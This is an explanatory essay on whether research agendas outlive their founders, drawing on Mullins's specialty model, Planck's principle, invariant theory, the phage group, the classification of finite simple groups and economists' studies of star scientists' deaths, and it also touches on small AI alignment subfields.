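# Whether research agendas outlive their founders in small scientific communities

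## What it means for a research agenda to outlive its founder

A research agenda is a set of questions, methods and working assumptions that guides several projects over years. Many agendas start with a founder, meaning one person or two or three close collaborators who set the questions and do most to lead the work. A founder exits when they die, move to another institution, take up another topic or publicly decide that the approach was a mistake. A successor is a researcher who continues the agenda without the founder. Sociologists and historians of science have studied the rise and decline of research groups since the 1960s, and economists have more recently measured what follows when a leading scientist dies. Succession is most pressing where only a handful of people work on a problem, since there may be nobody to take over.

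Founders have a lot of influence while they are present. MIT News quotes the economist Pierre Azoulay, who studies scientific careers: "if you're successful, you get to set the intellectual agenda of your field". He counts this among the rewards that draw people into science.

### Agendas, subfields, schools and organisations

An agenda is easily confused with the people and institutions around it. A subfield is a narrow area of research whose members work on the same problems, whether or not they work together, and it can contain several agendas. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, notes that rival groups within a specialty can disagree for decades about what counts as a proper question, method or answer. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, warned that a specialty has no natural boundary, so the choice of which publications to count determines who looks central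 and who looks marginal. Chubin also listed fifteen terms that scholars had used for such communities, from "problem area" to "theory group", and thought that only "invisible college" had caught on. An invisible college is an informal network of scientists who work in different places but swap drafts and meet at conferences.

A research school is narrower than a subfield and sits in one place. Servos adopts the historian Gerald Geison's definition of a school as a small group of mature scientists who pursue a fairly coherent programme alongside advanced students, in the same institution and in constant direct contact. An organisation, by contrast, is a legal body with a budget and a payroll. It can drop an agenda and continue, and an agenda can move to a new organisation or spread over several. So a laboratory's closure does not necessarily mean that its agenda has ended.

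### Mullins's four stages

How well an agenda can do without its founder depends partly on how far the people around it have organised themselves. In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, brought a few sociologists together in his office at Yale to study such groups. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, was one of them, and recalls that they first had to find out whether scientists with the same problems formed social groups at all, or simply read one another's papers. Another was Nicholas Mullins, who went on to describe how a group of this kind grows. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, drew his model from the phage group, the physicists and biologists whose work on viruses of bacteria helped to start molecular biology, and a year later he applied it to American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the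 model and criticises it at length. It has four stages:

1. *Normal.* Scientists with similar interests have little contact. Each makes short commitments to several areas at once, and nobody is forming groups of students.
2. *Network.* A successful piece of work draws like-minded researchers together. Pairs and threes talk regularly, write papers together, recruit one another and take on students, though the pairings keep changing. If things go well, the group may publish a statement of its programme.
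3. *Cluster.* The members now think of themselves as a group, and outsiders often have a name for them. Typically three or more researchers with doctorates, and some graduate students, gather round key figures at one or a few institutions and produce a large amount of work.
4. *Specialty.* The students succeed in their own right and take jobs elsewhere. Institutions create posts that belong to the subject and train people to fill them.

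Mullins's term "normal" is confusing because he was building on the work of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used "normal science" for the orderly solving of puzzles within a settled framework. In Mullins's scheme, such work comes last, in the specialty.

Mullins held that a cluster is still vulnerable because it has no formal structure. Conversation and co-authorship hold it together, and these ties between particular people lapse when one of them goes. Membership turns over quickly even when the group is flourishing. A specialty, by contrast, has what he called a "regular process for training and recruitment". If the holder of a chair in the subject retires, the university can advertise the chair, but a cluster has no such post to fill. Mullins thought that even a good programme needs a training centre, funds and an organiser. In a small group the organiser and the main thinker are likely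 to be the same person, so the person who has gone was very often also the one who found the money and chose the students.

As a specialty grows, its members may share a framework and a rough sense of what needs doing while hardly knowing one another. The warmth of the original circle therefore fades at about the time the subject is no longer likely to die out, and an early member could easily mistake this for decline.

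The model deserves some caution. Harvey objects that Mullins identified his groups in hindsight, relied mainly on secondary sources, and sorted people into groups by rules loose enough to fit almost any history. In his account of sociology at the University of Chicago, Mullins suggested that the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead helped to break up the group and reduce its graduate student numbers in the 1930s, but he did not mention the economic depression or the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, another leading figure. It is easy to overstate the effect of any founder's departure in this way. Mullins himself believed that most groups never affect the course of science, so an agenda that fades after its founder leaves or dies may already have been fading. His point about posts and recruitment is more secure because it does not depend on a particular interpretation of Chicago or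 the phage group. An institution can fill a defined post when its holder leaves, but no one is responsible for replacing personal friendships.

### Four things that can survive

Saying that a research agenda has outlived its founder can mean that people still work on it, that someone still asks its questions, that researchers still use its methods, or that researchers outside it still draw on its results. These often go together, but not always.

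Suppose a botanist starts a group of five to find out how certain mosses revive after years of dryness. She builds a chamber that dries plants at a controlled speed, and the group publishes tables of how long each species survives. Then she dies. Within three years her four colleagues have all left for jobs in crop science, and one of them takes the chamber and uses it on wheat. Climate modellers keep citing the tables. Ten years later, a laboratory on another continent, where nobody ever met her, starts studying how mosses revive, using gene sequencing. Measured by people, the agenda ended within three years of her death, but measured by citations it never stopped. Research on her question stopped for a decade and resumed with a different method, while her drying method stayed in use throughout for crop research.

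Alternatively, three of the colleagues might stay in the old laboratory and keep its name, but turn the mosses into pollution sensors because the only funding available is for pollution monitoring. The people and the chamber would still be there, but nobody would be working on the founder's question.

Each measure can mislead. A head count raises Chubin's problem of where to draw the subfield's boundary, such as whether the colleague with the wheat is still inside it. It can also make an insular group look healthier than it is. Servos reports that Diana Crane, in her 1972 book on invisible colleges, reserved the word "school" for followers who accept a leader's ideas uncritically and can start their own journal to escape outside referees. Such a group might last long after its founder's death without learning anything. Citations are the easiest to count and probably the weakest sign that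 an agenda is still alive, since people can use a result without being interested in the problem that produced it.

It is less clear whether questions or methods are harder to pass on. Much of the skill and judgement in research is tacit, meaning that people pick it up from one another and never fully write it down, and the usual worry is that laboratory technique will disappear with its master. Servos suspects that technique is only a small part of what masters pass on. He suggests that their sense of which problems matter and how to phrase them, and the enthusiasm that keeps students going, may be more important, but he does not test this. If he is right, successors could inherit every technique a founder had and still not know what to do next. He allows, however, that a textbook full of its author's personality, such as Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, may sometimes stand in for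 the person.

### Four kinds of exit

Death is the only exit that is clearly final. The founder can no longer advise, write references, defend the work or stand in anyone's way. A death also gives the rest of the subfield almost no evidence about the agenda's merits, because its cause is usually unrelated to them. Deaths are therefore useful to researchers who want to isolate the effect of losing a leader. Founders who leave in other ways usually have reasons for going, and those reasons might have ended the agenda anyway.

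When founders leave their host institution, they may take the agenda with them. Students follow, or a grant moves, and the work restarts elsewhere under the same leadership. The agenda then collapses at the old institution but continues in the subfield. Those who stay behind can still ask the founder for advice, but they may have lost the person who argued for their budget. At this point we can ask whether the agenda has outlived the founder's presence at the old institution, but not whether it has outlived the founder's leadership, because the founder still leads it.

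When a founder changes topic, everyone stays in place, but the agenda loses the founder's time. Colleagues may also conclude that the person who knew the agenda best now sees more promise elsewhere, and start looking for other topics themselves. The founder doesn't always intend to suggest this, and colleagues could be wrong to infer it, since people also change topic out of boredom or because another subject has better funding.

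A founder who publicly rejects the agenda says that its questions were badly posed or that its assumptions do not hold, and gives reasons that successors must answer if they want to recruit anybody. This is likely to harm the questions more than the methods, which people can still use for other purposes. But successors may also think the founder is wrong and continue with a clearer idea of what they have to show. In practice the kinds of departure overlap. A founder can leave an institution and reject its agenda in the same week, which makes it hard to tell which caused the damage.

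### Planck's remark and its early tests

According to an older idea, the death of leading scientists is good for science. The physicist Max Planck, who began quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", rather than by persuading those opponents. The shorter version, that science progresses one funeral at a time, comes from the economist Paul Samuelson.

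Early tests of whether older scientists were slower to accept a new theory gave Planck little support. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. The few who still rejected it after 1869, ten years after the *Origin of Species*, were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among the large majority who had accepted it by then, age had no connection with how quickly they did so. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker returned to the question in 1995. Hektoen International summarises a test, apparently theirs, that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists on evolution from 1859 to 1869 and found no influence of age. Planck's remark therefore fits a stubborn minority, but most of Darwin's audience changed their minds within their lifetimes.

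Evidence from geology contradicts Planck more strongly. Before 1966, when most earth scientists still rejected the idea that the continents move, the few who accepted it tended to be well into their careers. Those who had accepted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a 2025 paper on Planck's idea in fiction, attributes this to job security, which makes an unorthodox view less risky to hold. It describes the results of tests of the idea as mixed, and some recent work does find that younger scientists are more open to new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, finds that younger researchers' papers build on new ideas more often, and most often when a young first author works with an experienced last author. Steimer (2026), in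 *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that younger scientists more often replace established ideas, while older ones get better at making new connections between existing work.

The studies of who accepted Darwin's theory and continental drift cover only theories that won, so they leave out any new idea that its opponents managed to suppress. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, add that scientific revolutions may be the wrong place to look for the power of individuals, because they are rare and scientists have a lot to lose by resisting one already under way. A dominant figure might have more say over which approaches get a hearing in ordinary research, where the framework is settled. Their paper therefore examines what happens in a subfield after an eminent scientist dies, rather than the age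 of converts. This brings Planck's idea closer to the question of founders, and it raises the possibility that the end of an agenda hurts its members but benefits everyone else.

### Why the question comes up in AI alignment

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and a system can earn its rewards in ways nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about which approach will work. Some have formed small subfields around different agendas, and several of these have depended on a few people and one or two well-known founders. For years the best-known home of agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning agents, was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which later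 stopped supporting it. In Mullins's terms, a subfield like that is a cluster at most, because it has a name and a few committed researchers but hardly any permanent posts that an institution would have to fill again. A student considering joining one, or a funder considering funding it, has to guess whether the work would go on if the founder left.

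## How older research schools lapsed, dissolved or carried on

Historians and sociologists have followed a few older research schools well past the loss of their leaders, and three of these schools had very different outcomes. The last specialists in classical invariant theory, a branch of nineteenth-century algebra, died or retired with hardly any students. The phage group scattered because its subject had grown into molecular biology. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups lost their organiser in 1992 but kept working to his plan.

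### Invariant theory

Invariant theory began in the 1840s as the study of what stays the same in an algebraic expression when its variables change. For example, substituting x = pX + qY and y = rX + sY into ax² + bxy + cy² changes the coefficients a, b and c, while b² − 4ac is just multiplied by (ps − qr)², which depends only on the substitution. Mathematicians call such a quantity an invariant. Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester in England, and later Paul Gordan in Germany, worked out the invariants of much more complicated expressions by hand. Their central problem was whether each kind of expression has a finite list of invariants from which all the others follow by addition and multiplication. For ax² + bxy + cy², the list contains only b² − 4ac. Gordan proved in 1868 that a finite list exists for all such expressions in two variables, and his proof shows how to write it out.

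David Hilbert settled the general case in 1890 without writing out the invariants. He showed that one can pick finitely many invariants, f₁ to fₖ, so that every other invariant F equals a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ for some polynomials a₁ to aₖ. The multipliers need not be invariants, but a procedure that Cayley had devised turns each into one and keeps the equation true. Each multiplier has a lower degree than F, so repeating the step eventually expresses F in terms of f₁ to fₖ alone. In 1893 Hilbert wrote that he thought the theory had reached its main goals, and he moved on to other subjects. Mathematicians have often told the story as if the subject ended because Hilbert had solved the problem.

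The sociologist Charles Fisher did not accept this. After a first article on the theory's death in 1966, he followed the careers of its practitioners in Britain, the United States and Germany, and the state of the universities that employed them, in *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967). Mathematicians, he noted, usually explain a theory's fate by the merit of its ideas, and think about students and successors only when their specialty is rising, declining or under attack. But rival groups disagree about whether a theory is too computational or lacks interest, so a historian who explains the outcome by such a judgement is taking a side. Fisher thought that these arguments end only when one of the groups disappears. He also pointed out that a decisive theorem need not end work in a field. After Kurt Gödel proved that Hilbert's own plan for establishing the consistency and completeness of mathematics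 could not succeed, Hilbert and others went on working in mathematical logic because it had many other questions.

The dates fit Fisher's view fairly well. John Grace and Alfred Young published a textbook, *The Algebra of Invariants*, ten years after Hilbert's verdict, and Herbert Turnbull published another in 1928. But too few students took up the subject. Sylvester had trained a group at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, but he went back to England in 1883, and Fabian Franklin, one of the most gifted of the group, later left mathematics to edit a newspaper. Young spent much of his life as a country clergyman. Emmy Noether wrote her thesis under Gordan in 1907, in his style, then came to despise it and helped create modern abstract algebra instead.

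The mathematician Walter Whiteley, who wrote his thesis on invariant theory under Gian-Carlo Rota, tells a story about the final stage in *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories*, a message to a mailing list (Whiteley, 1999). He recalls that Rota visited Turnbull's university after Turnbull died. Rota's hosts took him to Turnbull's office and told him to box up whatever he liked, since nobody there was interested in the material. Whiteley places the office in Edinburgh, but Turnbull held his chair at St Andrews, so the story has changed somewhat in the telling. Whiteley also repeats a rumour that Noether and Bartel van der Waerden deliberately left invariant theory out of the textbook from which a generation learned modern algebra, because both had bad memories of their theses.

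When Turnbull retired in 1950, St Andrews gave his chair to Edward Copson, who worked in analysis. Fisher thought a new professor of physics would probably work on something close to the predecessor's topic, while mathematics is so diverse that successive professors' interests can be entirely unrelated. The earlier claim that a permanent post protects a subject therefore holds only if the post is reserved for that subject, which a general chair in mathematics is not.

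Hilbert's theorem could well have contributed to the lack of students. An able student choosing a topic in 1900 would have heard that the main problem was solved, and might have gone elsewhere. The careers Fisher describes cannot show that students would have come if Hilbert had never published. Whiteley believes that social causes mattered, but he also gives an intellectual one, which is that the search for finite lists had crowded out the geometry from which the subject began. A leader of the field, asked in the 1880s what it was good for, reportedly answered that it was useful for producing theses.

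Invariant theory then revived. David Mumford published *Geometric Invariant Theory* in 1965, a year before Fisher's first article on the subject's death, and used Hilbert's ideas to build spaces that classify geometric objects. From the 1970s Rota and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology revived the older symbolic calculations for use in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Bernd Sturmfels later took up Hilbert's notes on how to compute the lists in practice. Whiteley had left the field because almost nobody wanted to read about it. Twenty years later he published another part of his thesis because people in computational algebraic geometry now had a use for it.

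Judged by the number of people working on it, the invariant theory agenda had ended by about 1960. By then physicists were already using the diagrams that Young had invented for it. Its results stayed in use, and Hilbert's finiteness theorem is still a standard part of training in algebra. Interest in its questions faded for a few decades and then revived, partly because computers could now do the long calculations that had made them look tedious. The revival depended on the old books and papers rather than on an unbroken line of teachers.

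### The phage group

Max Delbrück, a German physicist who moved to California in 1937, wanted to know how living things copy themselves. He studied the simplest ones he could find, the bacterial viruses known as phages. He hoped to find a paradox that known physics could not resolve, as physicists studying atoms had a generation earlier.

Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey made this work easy to join. To make the basic measurement, a researcher waited a few hours and then counted the clear spots where viruses had killed bacteria in a dish. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages and the same strain of bacteria so that laboratories could compare results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor taught newcomers the techniques in a few weeks. The course continued for a quarter of a century, bringing new researchers into the field, and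 other people could run it. In the early 1950s Delbrück was able to switch to studying how a fungus responds to light without the phage work suffering much.

In 1953 James Watson, who had been Luria's doctoral student, and Francis Crick answered Delbrück's question by proposing that DNA is a double helix whose two strands each serve as a template for the other. Ordinary chemistry was enough to explain copying, and the paradox Delbrück had expected never turned up. The research he had organised succeeded even though the assumption that had brought him into biology was wrong.

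The members of the phage group became molecular biologists. Their methods went into general use, and later biologists turned phages into tools for moving genes. Soon there was no reason to call anyone a member of the group. A count of people who used the name would have fallen sharply in the 1960s, when the number of people doing the work was growing fastest.

This group and the invariant theorists both saw their central question answered, with almost opposite results. Hilbert's theorem left his colleagues with calculations that few outsiders wanted. The double helix immediately raised questions about how cells read the genetic code and switch genes on and off, and people with phage training were well placed to work on them. Whether an agenda continues after its central question is answered may depend mainly on how many good problems the answer opens up for people with the same skills.

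The usual account of the phage group overstates its part in founding molecular biology. Much of that account comes from a volume of recollections that members wrote for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966. John Kendrew, who had worked out the structure of a protein at Cambridge, objected in a review that the book gave little room to the people who had studied large molecules with X-rays. Molecular biology had other origins too, and it might well have appeared without Delbrück.

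### The finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of three broad families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

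Otto Hölder asked for a list of all finite simple groups in 1892, according to *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), a history of the classification. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed a way to get it by picking an element of order two and studying the elements that commute with it. An element of order two is one that undoes itself when applied twice. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group outside the most elementary family contains such an element, so Brauer's method could be applied to all of those groups. Daniel Gorenstein joined a project whose question was already old. He was its founder only in the sense that he did the most to lead it from 1972, when he set out a 16-step plan for the whole proof.

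Solomon (1995), who took part in the classification of finite simple groups, recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that in 1972 no leading group theorist except Gorenstein expected to see the proof finished that century. By 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was nearly solved. Parts of Gorenstein's plan were out of date within months, but it gave group theorists problems to work on and confidence. Remmert and Waldecker add that it divided the task into cases, so a young mathematician could take one and contribute without mastering the rest. Gorenstein assigned the cases and kept track of them. Remmert and Waldecker do not think the classification would have been impossible without him. Another person or a group might have taken over his role, or decades might have passed with cases solved one by one and no end in sight. But they insist that somebody had to have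 the whole proof in mind.

Gorenstein announced in 1981 that the classification of finite simple groups was finished, but one large case was still incomplete. It rested on an 800-page typescript by Geoffrey Mason, who had stopped work on it because he believed a newer method would soon give a better proof. In 1989 other mathematicians noticed that the typescript did not cover certain small subcases. Michael Aschbacher circulated a repair in 1992, and he and Stephen Smith published a full 1,221-page treatment of the case in 2004.

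Meanwhile, Gorenstein had started a second project in 1982, recruiting Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to rewrite the entire argument in an orderly series of books, the second-generation proof. He died of lung cancer in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Lyons told Scientific American that he and Gorenstein had talked three times the day before he died, all about the proof. The sixth volume came out in 2005 and the seventh in 2018, and ten of an expected twelve are now in print. Gorenstein's name is still on the covers, and the ninth volume added Inna Capdeboscq, a mathematician at the University of Warwick who first met the subject in one of Solomon's classes.

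His death therefore interrupted two projects at different stages. Most of the original proof existed by then, and its last gap was closed by people who had been working on it for years. The rewriting had barely begun in print, but two co-authors had shared the plan for a decade. Both were still active when the long pause began after 2005, so his death does not explain it well. Scientific American reported in 2015 that recruiting was hard because many younger mathematicians regarded the proof as done and wanted something new. Success had reduced the supply of students, as it perhaps did in invariant theory.

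### Why the printed proof was not enough

The original proof fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and libraries hold nearly all of them. But in 2015 Scientific American suggested that four people, the youngest aged 66, might be the only ones alive who understood it. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told the magazine. The next case, in which the test of understanding was very simple, helps show why people should worry about losing something already in print.

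Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. This laser runs on gas at atmospheric pressure, which makes it hard to build because the electric discharge that powers it tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968, kept it secret for two years and then announced it. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser fired.

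Harry Collins met nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Even visits often failed, because the people who had built the original laser did not know which of its features mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory once noticed that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which everybody had thought insignificant. He credited his long experience for noticing it. One group could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve prescribed by its source's equations and thought the problem could not be solved, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

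People who worry about a founder's exit usually have this tacit knowledge in mind. But some of what the learners lacked was not tacit. Scientists told Collins that the early articles were meant to claim priority, with some information held back, and that hosts tended to answer visitors' questions without volunteering more. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and one British and one French laboratory did arrive at a later version within six months of the Canadians. It makes little difference to a successor whether the people who left could not explain something or were never asked about it.

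Collins believed that theoretical work depends on the same kind of skill, though less visibly. Even school algebra relies on unwritten rules about how to use the letter x. His study of lasers cannot prove that, but the history of the finite simple groups fits it quite well. Solomon writes that until about 1975 there were always people who read and digested the big papers as they came out. Between 1976 and 1980 at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived, more than the community could absorb. Each author wrote in a personal style and assumed knowledge that colleagues had. A newcomer who read every page would still have had to work out which papers mattered, which had superseded others and how the cases fitted together, which only the veterans knew.

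The second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups was an attempt to write the proof down before the mathematicians who understood it died. It opens with an overview and outline, states its background results in one place, and aims to cut the whole to 3,000 or 4,000 pages. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published a 350-page guide to the original. Richard Foote, another group theorist, told Scientific American that a proof as scattered as the original turns into folklore, which people believe but cannot check, unless someone writes it up this way. But Capdeboscq joined the project after taking a class and then being asked by Solomon for help, so people came even to the effort to write everything down through personal contact.

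### The computer-checked proof

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. By contrast, Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* records that Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent more than six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem alone.

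The agents followed the original proof rather than the tidier second-generation volumes, according to the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They found many small slips in the published work and 34 more serious departures from what the formal proof required. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which lists the unbalanced groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a group G as unbalanced if it contains an element t of order two such that O(C) does not lie inside O(G), where C is the set of elements of G that commute with t, and O(H) is the largest normal subgroup of a group H that has an odd number of elements. The theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which the agents found counterexamples. The theorem is true, but the classification had rested on this incorrect proof for forty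 years.

The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* that Axiom turned to Lyons and Solomon for its repair. According to the article, the mathematicians worked out a new route from ideas Solomon had published in 1976, and Axiom's system then proved the new theorem that route needed. Lyons was about eighty by then and Solomon was in his late seventies.

This formalisation preserves the result more securely than a book could. Nobody now has to trust four ageing experts that the list of simple groups is complete, and a published map shows which statements depend on which. The formalisation also exposes hidden assumptions. Han (2026) makes the same point about an earlier, partial formalisation by a team based at Tsinghua University in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, explaining that mathematicians write for readers who can supply a missing condition or see past a misprint,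 whereas a proof checker accepts neither.

It also weakens the pessimistic reading of Collins. The agents rebuilt most of the argument from the literature without years of apprenticeship, so a patient enough reader could recover from print much of what had looked tacit. The laser builders had no such reader, and their problem was partly with the apparatus. Living experts did help the agents with the hardest gap, and nobody knows how long the agents would have taken without them.

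A formal proof is much less useful for explaining why Gorenstein divided the problem as he did, or which of its methods might work on something else. Remmert and Waldecker write that a proof can escape human oversight either because it is scattered over so many papers that no one can grasp it as a whole or because a computer does part of it out of sight. Formalisation removes the doubt about correctness in both cases, but no person will read 43 million lines for the ideas. Mathematicians will still need the second-generation volumes, the veterans or perhaps an AI system that can explain the code to learn those ideas, and the field will still need group theorists who want to work on the next question.

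### What lasting schools had in common

Historians began to compare research schools closely after 1972, when Jack Morrell contrasted Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen, in Germany, with Thomas Thomson's in Glasgow. Liebig's laboratory became a model for the world, while Thomson's faded. In Servos's summary of Morrell's account, a research school needs patrons, a regular intake of students, a stock of problems that predictable methods can solve in limited time, a reliable way of reaching readers, and a leader who can point people in productive directions. Liebig had improved the apparatus for measuring how much carbon and hydrogen a substance contains, so that an average student could get publishable results, and he edited a journal in which to print them. Gerald Geison, comparing a larger set of schools in 1981, added that the successful ones let students publish early under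 their own names and placed them in jobs elsewhere.

A founder's death directly removes only a school's leader. The phage group had most of the other things on the list: cheap methods, problems of manageable size and a course that brought in students every summer. The classification had its list of cases and also had patrons, including the United States Air Force, which Remmert and Waldecker found in the archives had paid $133,500 for a single year of group theory at Princeton in 1968–69. The invariant theorists had journals and plenty of calculations to do, but few students and almost no posts where those students could have taught the subject.

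A famous leader does not make up for a failure to hire replacements. Whiteley describes how geometry declined at the University of Toronto, where Donald Coxeter, perhaps the best-known geometer of the twentieth century, worked. The university did not replace members of Coxeter's circle as they retired or died, and by 1999 only one was left. Coxeter's collection of papers had gone to York University, across the city.

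These lists need careful handling because Morrell and Geison mostly asked why schools flourished under their leaders, rather than why any continued afterwards. Servos stresses that no single ingredient explains success and that what helps a school in one setting can harm it in another. He also notes that historians often decide which schools succeeded by judging how fruitful their ideas were, and that such judgements are uncertain.

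A bigger difficulty is that historians can study only the schools that left records. Remmert and Waldecker work from published surveys, obituaries, personal papers and interviews with leading contributors, which people produce only when a project has gone rather well. Even Thomson, the failure in Morrell's comparison, was a well-known professor. A group of four whose founder changed topic after three years would probably have left a few papers and no obituary that mentioned the agenda. If most small agendas end like that, the well-documented cases make survival look more common than it is, and they cannot show how much more. Lists of what successful schools shared have the same problem, because the forgotten groups may also have had inexpensive methods and loyal students. Invariant theory was lucky to have generations of books behind it and a visitor who wanted the contents of Turnbull's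 office.

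## What happens to collaborators when a leading scientist dies

A single case such as the phage group cannot show how much a leader's departure mattered, because nobody knows what would have happened if the leader had stayed. Economists have therefore studied many scientists who died suddenly, comparing the later work of their coauthors with that of similar people whose collaborators lived.

### Death as a natural experiment

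Famous scientists can choose able colleagues, so comparing their collaborators with other researchers would be misleading. Tracking the same researcher before and after a collaboration ends would not help much either. Partners often separate because the work has gone stale or one of them has found something better, and either would change their output anyway.

A heart attack ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how the research is going. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because chance determines who is affected, roughly as random assignment would. They analyse it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a matched unaffected group. Suppose the dead scientist's collaborators go from 10 papers a year to 11, while their matched counterparts go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of the death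 is a loss of one paper a year, about 8% of the 12 the collaborators would otherwise have written, even though their output rose. This assumes that the two groups would have kept pace with each other without the death. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups kept pace beforehand.

The method measures what collaborators lose when the scientist dies, which may be much less than what they had already learned from the scientist. It works best for unexpected deaths, so the results apply to groups that had no time to prepare, whereas a founder who moves or changes topic can usually hand over their work and answer questions afterwards. It also requires many deaths of scientists with well-documented careers, which in practice means eminent scientists in large fields.

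### The 112 life scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied the method to American life scientists, and most later work builds on theirs. They began with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, many patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or one of several selective awards. Of these, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. After reading the obituaries, they dropped 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had died at an average age of 57, after publishing about 140 papers each.

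These 112 stars had 5,267 collaborators with posts at American medical schools, an average of 47 each. For each collaborator, the economists looked for a counterpart among the co-authors of elite scientists who had not died. They sorted people into narrow bins by career stage, recent and total output, how often and how recently they had written with their star, and how much other scientists cited that star, then picked a counterpart at random from the same bin. They found one for 5,064 of the collaborators.

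They measured output as the number of papers a collaborator published each year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more. This measure is crude, since good journals also publish weak papers, but it would fall if a collaborator began publishing in minor journals instead. In their model, expected output equals exp(βD + a + t + p). D is 0 until the year after the star's death and 1 from then on, a depends on the collaborator's career stage, t on the calendar year, and p on the pair of scientists. The estimate of β was −0.086, and since exp(−0.086) is 0.918, output fell by 8.2%.

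Part of that fall occurs because collaborators can no longer write new papers with the star. When the economists counted only papers that collaborators wrote without the star, the fall was about 5%, which is why they summarise the loss as 5 to 8%. The loss built up slowly, became statistically significant only after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing. They suggest that collaborators took some time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not feel the absence until they next applied for a grant, typically every three to five years. Grief would probably have caused a sharp drop followed by a recovery. As a check, the economists assigned made-up dates of death to the comparison scientists' stars and found no effect.

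The average collaborator had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them published nine years before the death, so even a loss of 5 to 8% is surprising. Because most of these ties were loose, the average describes a wide circle of acquaintances better than the three or four colleagues who would have to keep a small agenda going.

### Who lost most

Collaborators tended to lose more output when they worked on the same subjects as the star. Azoulay and colleagues measured this overlap with the subject terms that the National Library of Medicine attaches to every paper it indexes. They calculated how many of a collaborator's terms also appeared on the star's papers in the five years before the death, excluding papers the two had written together. The quarter of collaborators with the greatest overlap lost roughly 12% more than the rest, whose output fell by 6 or 7%. Collaborators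 of the most cited stars also lost more than others, but those of the best-funded stars did not.

About one in eight collaborators worked at the star's institution, and they did no worse than those elsewhere. This result is hard to interpret because a local colleague may lose a protector but gain laboratory space, and the institution may step in to help.

People who had written ten or more papers with the star did not lose significantly more output than people who had written one or two. These frequent coauthors seem to have published about 6% more with others afterwards, which made up for only part of their loss, though the estimate is imprecise. Former students lost no more than anyone else, nor did collaborators of stars who had sat on grant review panels. If stars had mattered mainly because they helped people close to them get funding and other opportunities, these groups should have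 lost the most.

The one exception was that collaborators had no net loss if they and the star had only ever been middle authors on their joint papers. In the life sciences, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author heads the laboratory, so two middle authors may hardly know each other. A loss therefore seems to require some real acquaintance, but beyond that, the overlap in their work mattered more than how often they had published together.

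Azoulay and colleagues concluded that collaborators had lost a source of ideas they could not replace, and that part of a star's field "dies along with him". They describe their case as circumstantial, which seems right, because the extra loss among the closest quarter of collaborators is only just statistically significant and they could not rule out that some stars had helped colleagues by influencing journal editors. Their finding about students also leaves out the people who matter most to a founder's agenda, the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the laboratory when the star died. It covers only former students who were at least five years past their degree and had obtained posts at American medical schools.

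### Intellectual distance

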